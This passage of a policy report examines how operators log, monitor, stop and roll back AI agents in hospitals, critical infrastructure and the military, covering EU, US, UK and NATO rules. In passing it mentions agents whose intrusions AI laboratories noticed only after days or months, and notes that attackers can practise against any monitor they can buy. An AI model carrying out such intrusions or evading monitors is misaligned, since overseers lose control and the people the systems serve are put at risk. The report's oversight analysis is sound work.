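Keeping the logs for six months would not be difficult. At 20 actions a minute, the hospital agent takes about 5.3 million actions in that time. If each action takes 2 kilobytes to log, the total is about 10.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Six months is also longer than the longest detection delay in the 2026 incidents, which was up to 74 days in the Medicare case.

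The contents of those logs are a bigger problem. Article 12 requires logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies minimum fields only for certain biometric systems. A provider could therefore log that an agent changed a firewall rule but omit the original rule, which an engineer would need to undo the change.

The duty also covers only the logs each party controls. A model supplier might hold the text of the agent's context while the hospital holds the gateway's record of the agent's tool calls. Both could comply, but neither would have the whole trace unless their contract allowed them to combine these records.

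Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Medical devices already have their own reporting rules, so for them this duty covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law.

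If the hospital agent disconnected the infusion pumps for 40 minutes and nurses prevented any injury, this would probably not count as a serious incident. The authorities, and other hospitals using the same agent, might never hear of it. Near misses are often the least harmful way to learn about a fault, so an operator should collect reports of them even where no law requires it.

### When the EU duties apply, and to which agents

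The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure, employment and credit assessment among those uses. The articles apply to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

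EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 still apply from the general start date of August 2, 2026, because the amendments did not postpone their chapter. But the amendments did postpone the article that defines high-risk systems, so in practice the duties will cover almost no systems until December 2027.

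The amendments also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Providers still need a monitoring system and a plan, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out.

These rules also exempt older systems until their design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system into service before the relevant date, the exemption covers that unit and later ones of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless of design changes.

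This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years. An agent that depends on a rented model may have to change whenever the supplier retires that model, perhaps every year or two. A new model could well count as a significant change, since it can alter every decision the agent makes. The exemption could also give providers a reason to postpone improvements, such as a redesigned stop procedure, that would bring the whole system under the new rules.

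It is far from certain that the Act would treat a civilian version of the hospital agent as high-risk. The infrastructure category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union now defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure endangers people or property. A hospital network agent might meet the second part of this definition, since its failure can disconnect infusion pumps. But a hospital's internal network is not clearly part of critical digital infrastructure, and an agent that only maintains a network is probably not a medical device.

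The Commission was still drafting its classification guidelines in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Until it finishes them, a hospital should not assume that the law will require its supplier to provide logs or a stop procedure.

The European Union moved machinery out of the AI Act's main system and told the Commission to write matching rules into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. Those rules must reflect the provider's duties on logs, oversight, monitoring and reporting, but they are not required to reflect Article 26, which covers deployers. A factory that uses a robot might therefore have no duty to keep the robot's logs unless other law imposes one.

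None of the six articles creates a general duty to undo what an AI system has done. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires that a person be able to reverse the system's output. That may be enough when a system recommends whether to admit a patient and nobody has acted on the recommendation. But an agent's output may already be a deleted record or a delivered order, and overriding the decision does not restore the record or recall the order.

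Article 20 of the Act requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Neither would reverse changes the agent had already made. Other laws may require compensation, but that would not restore the data either.

### Standards for AI logs

A technical standard could settle what a log has to contain. Under EU law, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The delay in producing these standards was one reason for postponing the Act.

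The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025, but a draft does not create that presumption. The finished standard would also have to cover chatbots, image classifiers and industrial controllers, so it might not require the fields an agent's operator needs to reverse an action. OpenTelemetry's conventions fit agents more closely, but they omit some of those fields by default.

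CISA found that current international AI standards generally suit office IT better than industrial equipment. The three European documents it recommends concern cybersecurity and the data supply chain. They can help protect a log from intruders, but operators of industrial equipment will still have to decide what the log should record.

Until a suitable standard exists, the hospital can test its log. An engineer picks 20 changes from the previous month at random and tries to reverse each one on a copy of the network, using only the log. If three entries lack the old value, she knows which fields to add to the log before a real rollback is needed.

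### Data recorders in automated cars

Vehicle regulators specify more exactly what a machine must record. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car on certain roads while the driver is ready to take over. It binds manufacturers that seek approval under it in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States.

Each car needs a recorder that stores a short list of events:

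- The driver or the system switches automated driving on or off.
- The system asks the driver to take over.
- The system begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre.
- The recorder detects a collision.
- The car or the lane-keeping system has a severe failure.

Each entry has a date, a time accurate to about a second, the reason where relevant, and the software version. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation and make it retrievable after a crash of a specified severity. The list is short because investigators mainly need to know whether the person or the machine was in control.

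The regulation also specifies that if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which slows it to a stop. The manoeuvre can start no sooner than ten seconds after the request. An investigator can later see from the recorder when the request came and when the manoeuvre began.

Three features would transfer well to a general-purpose agent's recorder: logging every change of control between the agent and a person, attaching a version number to each entry, and keeping the data safe when the rest of the system fails. In the hospital, the log would show whether the duty officer had already taken over when someone changed a firewall rule.

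The short list would not transfer to the hospital agent. A note in the regulation suggests storing 2,500 events, which should cover about six months of driving. At 20 actions a minute, the agent would fill that space in 125 minutes, and the recorder would then start overwriting its oldest entries. A car's lane-keeping system also has only a few states, unlike an agent with a dozen tools.

### Approved change plans for medical devices

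In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan, including updates to an AI system, without a new submission for each one.

The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI devices divides a plan into three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining an image-reading program on scans from a new type of scanner.
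2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

Suppose a company's program finds signs of bleeding in brain scans, and the company's plan requires any retrained version to detect at least 95% of cases in a fixed test. A version that detects 96% can go into use if it passes the other tests, but one that detects 93% cannot. If the company wants the program to look for tumours as well, it has to return to the FDA, because that would change what the program is for.

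The hospital could use the same method for its agent, deciding in advance that the network team may add a new firewall model to the device list after 200 successful tests, but that a new AI model or the power to patch servers needs a full review. This is stricter than deciding after each update whether it looks important, and it prevents small changes from adding up to a different agent that nobody reviewed.

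But medical devices are easier to describe than the hospital agent. A bleeding detector has one purpose and a test set with known answers. The agent does many tasks, and a correct repair on one ward may be wrong on another. The device's manufacturer also controls its updates, while the hospital's model supplier can change a safety filter overnight and the agent can change its own memory during any task. An approved plan would need to cover or block both kinds of change.

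The law lets the FDA require a change plan to include notification if the device does not work as intended. This could alert hospitals to a bad update quickly, but someone would still have to find the patients whose scans the faulty version had misread and review those scans. Like the vehicle recorder, the change plan makes the system easier to investigate and control, but neither regime provides a general way to undo harm.

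### What operators do now

Direct evidence about agents in critical services is weak, despite the volume of guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate reports growing use of agents in critical infrastructure and defence but gives no figures, so its account is little help in judging how many can only read data and how many can change it.

CISA describes a cautious pattern in industry, in which operators typically run predictive models close to the equipment to spot anomalies and forecast maintenance. They typically run language models on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the equipment. Some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads, but this is very different from letting a language model choose its own series of commands to a turbine.

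One of the better-documented examples of direct AI control is a cooling system for Google's data centres, which Google and its AI company DeepMind described in 2018. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best settings within a set of safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked those settings again before applying them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules would take over.

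Google reported average energy savings of around 30%. The company assessed its own system, which was not a language model, and the example is now old. Still, it shows that an operator can build in independent checks and a working fallback without losing the benefit of automation. Cooling changes slowly enough to leave time for these safeguards. The system made a decision every five minutes, while the hospital agent takes 100 actions in that time.

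In health care, much of the testing has involved systems that advise clinicians but leave the decision to them, like the chatbot that prepared consultations between doctors. Such trials can measure whether the advice is useful, but they provide little evidence about how to stop an agent that acts or reverse what it has done. A hospital should not treat a good result for a consultation tool as support for giving an agent control of its network.

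The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic study, examined 30 prominent agents across many kinds of work. It drew on public documents and correspondence with developers, and found that most developers shared little about safety and evaluation. For some autonomous agents, it found no documented way to stop a run. Those agents may have an unpublicized stop function, but a hospital can't include it in its emergency procedures without knowing it exists.

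Some suppliers added safeguards only after a customer or third party had needed them, as with Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions and OpenAI's time limits for responding to alarms.

The table separates what the law requires from what governments advise and what operators have been seen to do:

| Capability | Binding rules | Government advice | Observed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | EU: automatic logs for high-risk AI, from December 2027. UN Regulation 157: event recorders in automated cars | Australian Signals Directorate: comprehensive logs by default. CISA: a distinct identity for the AI system | Some common software leaves out a tool call's arguments by default |
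| Monitoring | EU: duties on providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Australian Signals Directorate: several independent monitors. DTA: continuous monitoring | AI laboratories took days or months to notice some agents' intrusions |
| Human control and stopping | EU: a stop procedure for high-risk AI, from December 2027, and kill functions in automated trading | DTA: minimum requirements for kill switches. CISA: limits on active control without a person | Google's operators could switch to conventional control; some agents have no documented stop |
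| Changing or restoring a version | US: an FDA-approved plan lets a medical device change without a new submission | Australian Signals Directorate: a way back to known-good behaviour. CISA: fallback to a system without AI | OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day |
| Undoing effects | No general duty in the EU AI Act | Australian Signals Directorate: reversibility after a task. DTA: automatic rollbacks as one kind of fail-safe | Railway holds deletions for 48 hours |

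An operator can make some of this advice binding through its contracts. CISA recommends that agreements with cloud suppliers cover incident response, audits and support. The hospital could also require its agent's supplier to record the old value before every change, keep the previous version available for a fixed period, and join one recovery drill a year. It could require the parts supplier to accept electronic cancellations for the first 24 hours. The hospital could then reverse a wrong order, an ability that no current rule on AI would give it.

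## Rules and operating practice in defence

The hospital agent works on a military network, so its operators must also follow their armed forces' rules on AI. The most detailed of those rules concern weapons, whose effects nobody can reverse. Many military agents have tasks more like the hospital agent's, and safeguards designed for a missile would stop an ordering system from working.

### From paperwork to weapons

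| Work | Example | What can come back after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Office and logistics | Drafting reports, ordering parts | Records, from a snapshot or log; deliveries, at a cost |
| Cyber operations | Blocking an intruder, or breaking into an enemy's network | Settings on the force's own network; little on anyone else's |
| Targeting support | Finding vehicles in drone video and proposing targets | The recommendation, until someone acts on it |
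| Weapons | Selecting and attacking a target | Nothing after impact |

Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a Pentagon task force that builds office agents alongside soldiers. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports his claims that one agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the head of the team that built the agents, and they measure only speed, not how often the agents were wrong. Mistakes in this kind of work can usually be repaired, but the repair may come too late. If a logistics agent sends ammunition to the wrong depot, a truck can bring it back the next day, but the unit that needed it may run out overnight.

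A cyber agent that wrongly blocks a server on its own network can unblock it. Actions on an enemy's network are harder to reverse, because the operator has no snapshot to restore and may lose access at any moment. An attack can also reveal a secret technique to the enemy, which cannot be undone.

Targeting agents help people choose what to attack. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, picks out objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. This description comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on October 14, 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. A commander can reject a proposed target without consequence, but approving it can lead to a strike within minutes.

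These kinds of work also depend on one another, because targeting staff rely on databases that others maintain. In May 1999, US aircraft aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that his staff had used a flawed method to locate the agency. None of the databases they checked contained the embassy's correct address, and no reviewer caught either mistake. China rejected this explanation. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that updates addresses in such a database would need the safeguards of a targeting system, even though it would look like office software.

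### Why military agents are harder to observe

Some military agents are meant to work where nobody at headquarters can watch them. The US Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help battalions and small units make decisions when they have lost contact with command, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty's summary of the cases GAO examined. The hospital can let a field clinic's sub-agent lose its permissions when the link fails, but doing the same to the Marine Corps agents would defeat their purpose.

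The log is easy to store locally, since an agent that takes 20 actions a minute for three days takes 86,400 actions, which fill about 173 megabytes at 2 kilobytes each. But headquarters cannot raise an alarm about any of them until the link returns, and the enemy may capture the machine first. The logger can protect old entries by encrypting them with a public key, while headquarters keeps the private key needed to decrypt them. This also prevents the unit's own officer from reading those entries, so she needs a readable copy of the last hour or so.

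Secrecy limits who can investigate. MeriTalk reports an example from Garrett Lee, who sells security software to governments for Broadcom. An AI system reads maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, each properly protected, and works out which units will be least ready to fight over the next 60 days, an assessment that no single source contained. A log of the system's answers would therefore need stricter protection than the source records, and fewer people could check it. METR's staff spent six days with OpenAI's transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, but few outsiders could get similar access to a classified network.

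A trace also breaks when a task crosses from an open network to a classified one, because the open network's log is not allowed to hold classified content. Each network can keep its own log and share only a trace identifier and a hash. An investigator cleared for both networks can then join the two logs.

An enemy can also make an accurate log misleading. If an inflatable tank fools a camera, the log will correctly record what the agent saw and why it proposed a strike. An intruder who could raise the hospital's false alarms from 29 to 300 a day would create 20 hours of work a day for the duty officer, who might switch the monitor off. Attackers can also practise against any monitor they can buy, which makes it a weaker defence than the tests used to sell it suggest. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a group that used several AI agents to test malicious code against commercial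 security products.

Operators may also have little time to decide. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

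The Patriot's crew were in effect an approval gate, although the Patriot was not an AI agent. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment needed 33 seconds to judge a request on the best screen. A Patriot crew working at that speed would have 27 seconds left to phone anyone, and automation bias would make them more likely to accept the system's output.

### What US rules require

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under the traceability principle, staff should understand how the department develops and uses its AI, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. Under the governability principle, a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people should be able to disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

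An agent could have the excellent design documents that the first principle calls for and still leave no record of which firewall rule it changed at 14:02. The second principle covers stopping a system but not repairing any damage it caused.

The department's Directive 3000.09 is more specific, but it applies to weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once somebody has activated it. The 2023 edition sets these main requirements:

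- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing.
- Its controls must show its status clearly and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off.
- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.
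- Testers must examine a weapon again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

A commander may exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, after which the weapon acts without a person approving each attack. The rule on breaking off an attack is essential because it may be the last safeguard before impact. Runtime assurance could enforce the boundary of the area, but it has no formula for distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

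The directive's first edition, in 2012, also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to prevent the weapons from selecting new targets on their own if communications failed.

The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or unarmed systems. This excludes an agent that shuts down an enemy's power station through the station's network. It also excludes an agent that only proposes targets, even if the officer who receives the proposals approves nearly all of them.

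### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

President Trump ordered a new edition on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and required a review every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 edition is the last confirmed text.

The content of the update is just as uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The central term is also in dispute. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The definition would matter for a system that picks targets and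 gives an officer ten seconds to object, because the system could avoid the senior review if the new edition counts her silence as human selection.

The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and its results, and to take "corrective action" where necessary. This goes further than the 2020 principle because it includes outcomes, and because corrective action could mean restoring a database as well as switching off an agent. How much further depends on guidance that the memorandum leaves to other officials, who also had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI systems.

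The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes recovery, but the definition covers loss of performance, lost data and leaks from AI systems. It might not cover a case where the hospital agent worked as designed but disconnected the wrong ward because of a bad device list. No other provision in the public text uses the term, though the order also called for a classified annex.

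EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy campaign group, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to speed up adoption while preserving clear accountability. The memorandum does keep commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. But without a record of what an AI agent did and on whose authority, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them is accountable.

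### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and directs officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. One of its leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

Some of these tools work very quickly. Tucker (2026) reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. If a tool proposes a target every ten seconds and an officer needs ten minutes to check one against independent sources, sixty proposals arrive during each check. She has to ignore most of them or approve targets she hasn't checked, and a faster model would increase the number she can't check.

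The 30-day rule also leaves little time to test recovery. Unless the supplier provides a model before its release, a unit that runs one full drill a week can complete only four. If all four succeed, the unit can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 53%. Automated tests can run thousands of times in a month, so the period may be long enough to find common software faults, but it is too short to establish whether an officer on duty at night will notice that the new model is doing something wrong.

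Changing the AI model in a weapon would presumably require new tests under the 2023 directive. Office agents have no equivalent rule. A sensible compromise would be to offer the new model to office staff within 30 days and let targeting and network teams keep their known-good version until they have tested its replacement.

The Pentagon's software guidance of September 2026 is more cautious than the strategy. It took effect on September 8, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* gives the main requirements:

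- Developers treat AI-generated code as unverified and remain fully accountable for it.
- A person reviews and approves any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety.
- Teams keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to produce or test the software.
- Suppliers of approved AI services let designated officials audit and monitor their use.

The record of versions would help engineers find every program that a faulty model had helped to write. But the guidance concerns writing software, and an agent often writes a short script and runs it seconds later. If the hospital agent used such a script to repair the pumps' connection, an engineer would have to approve it first under a strict reading, while a looser reading would treat it as another tool call that nobody needs to look at. The hospital should decide which reading applies before the pumps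 go offline.

### When a supplier or a government withdraws a model

Armed forces that rent models can lose access to them because of a political dispute, as well as when the vendor retires a model. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court.

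Here the customer's own government withdrew the model, but engineers still had to find every agent that used it, choose a replacement and retest each agent, as they would after a supplier's shutdown. Six months is generous compared with the same-day suspension of Fable 5, but it helps only an operator that already has a complete list of its agents and the models they use.

The June memorandum is meant to prevent suppliers from causing such a gap. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. GAO reports that the January strategy likewise calls for models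 free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

Part of this helps with rollback, because a supplier that can't change a model silently can't replace a known-good version with an untested one overnight. A contract could also require the supplier to keep the old version running. But a literal reading would also forbid some useful safeguards. For example, OpenAI's monitor can pause a conversation when it detects serious misbehaviour, and a pause prevents use. A military operator that removed this ability would have to run an equally capable monitor itself, with staff who could respond at any hour.

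### British, NATO and EU rules

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. This internal directive turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into mandatory and recommended instructions. The ministry's main branches must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and teams must assess the ethical risks of a system and escalate the most serious ones. Separately, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase about human judgment, this wording does not rule out a weapon that acts alone within limits a person has set.

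The main difference is that Britain's JSP 936 covers AI across the ministry's work in one document, which gives operators a place to start. An American operator has to combine general principles, a weapons directive, a presidential memorandum and software guidance, and still has no detailed rule for an agent that maintains a hospital network. Neither country's forces have published enough about actual agents to show which system works better.

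In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The governability principle closely follows the Pentagon's wording and provides for people to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Another principle combines explainability with traceability. Each country applies the principles for itself, so two allied forces could both claim to follow them while keeping incompatible logs. That would matter if a British agent passed a task to an American one and something went wrong halfway. Neither NATO's principles nor the Pentagon's mention restoring what a system has changed.

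The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion doesn't cover a network agent that a company sells to civilian hospitals as well as the military. A military hospital could therefore benefit from civilian logging rules by buying a product designed to meet them.

### What GAO's review found

GAO examined whether the Pentagon follows its own Responsible AI approach. A 2021 memorandum set six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets the policy, while the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of it.

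Auditors surveyed ten of these organisations about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The other seven said somebody would. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not, which does not necessarily mean those four projects carry less risk. Four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.

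This is weak evidence about the department as a whole. The Pentagon counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials said the true number was probably higher. GAO warned that ten selected cases cannot show how common a problem is. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A respondent who doesn't know about monitoring may also work on a project that will have it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some projects were at an early stage.

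The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy and the June memorandum, so it can't show the effect of either. It does establish that officials close to at least three real projects could not answer a basic question about observability. They should have been able to, because somebody has to design the logs and pay for the monitoring before a system enters service.

GAO's findings about the central office are firmer because they are counts from the department's records and officials. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts that February. A council meant to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the organisations said they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased.

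Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill its empty posts while the office was being reorganised. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office under the department's research chief lets it work much faster. That may well be true of delivering software, but three people can't offer much help to 378 projects, or 126 each.

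The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address its staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22, according to KJZZ. The tenets are also weaker than an order, since Czyz described them as coming from "a memo" that signals what the department should do, not from a department instruction.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks for the US Army, has given one of the fuller public accounts of military agents in use. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the agents at a conference on October 12, 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). The command began in April with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineering and analysing how to exploit weaknesses in a network. It has since mapped out a complete team of agents for protecting networks.

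According to Eubank, each team of agents checks in daily with a human team that reviews its work, and agents are retrained when necessary. The command decides task by task what an agent may do alone, and gives it more autonomy as it proves itself. He says all the work has a human in the loop for now.

This resembles the staged release planned for the hospital agent, and starting with human checks is sound. But the account comes from the command itself, and Eubank gave no error rates, no conditions for granting or withdrawing autonomy, and no results from tests of stopping or reversing an agent's actions.

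"A human in the loop" could also mean either that a person approves each important action, with a daily review as a useful extra check, or that the daily review is the only check. In the second case, an agent working at the hospital agent's rate could take up to 28,800 actions between reviews. Engineers might reverse most of those actions on the Army's own network, but they might not be able to reverse any in an attack on somebody else's.

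The Army's next project, Project Griffin, removes people from some decisions. It is to develop agents that detect malicious activity on Army networks and respond to it. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the first contracts would focus on responding, within limits set by a human operator. Those limits could use the classes of action described earlier. For example, an agent might isolate an infected laptop without approval, since reconnecting it takes seconds, but need approval to isolate a server that a field hospital depends on.

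### Lives lost by waiting and by hurrying

Supporters of rapid fielding argue that caution also causes deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully follow their users' intentions. Pugh makes a similar case for cyber defence, where attackers will use AI whatever rules the Army adopts. GAO's November report supports his view of the threat, describing agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. A defender who needs approval at every step may lose control of the network while waiting.

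In the war in Ukraine, drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An army without good defences against drones will keep losing soldiers while it waits for better defences.

Those who want slower fielding reply that an unreliable system also kills people, including the soldiers it is supposed to protect, as the Patriot battery did. It may also go unused. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI, because operators learn from testing what a system can and cannot do. Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons warned in September that the Pentagon's adoption of AI could be outpacing its governance.

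Both sides are describing deaths that can, in principle, be compared. Further testing saves lives on balance if:

p × H > b × T

Here T is the number of extra days of testing, and b is the number of lives the system would save per day in service. p is the chance that the tests find a deadly fault, and H is the number of people that fault would otherwise kill before somebody stopped it.

Suppose a system that warns soldiers of incoming drones would save one life every five days. Delaying it for 30 days of testing would lead to six more deaths. If the tests had a 10% chance of finding a fault that would kill 20 people, they would save two lives on average, so the army should field the system at once. Now suppose a targeting tool with the same chance of the same fault would save only one life every 50 days. The same delay would lead to 0.6 more deaths on average, fewer than the two that testing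 would prevent, so the army should test the tool first.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but they illustrate why fielding all military AI at the same speed makes little sense. Good monitoring and tested rollback reduce H, so an army can field a logistics agent early and correct its mistakes. Stopping a weapon quickly can prevent a second wrongful strike but not the first.

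The argument that delay loses lives is also weaker for the 30-day rule than for a first defence against drones. A unit that delays a new model usually keeps its old one, so b is only the difference between the two. If the old model already gives nearly as many useful warnings, another month of testing does little harm.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, although his memorandum only sets out a path to creating it by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "fires", meaning artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. A full trial every week until then, with no failures, would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. A weapon that can kill the wrong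 people on its first failure therefore needs far more than one trial a week.
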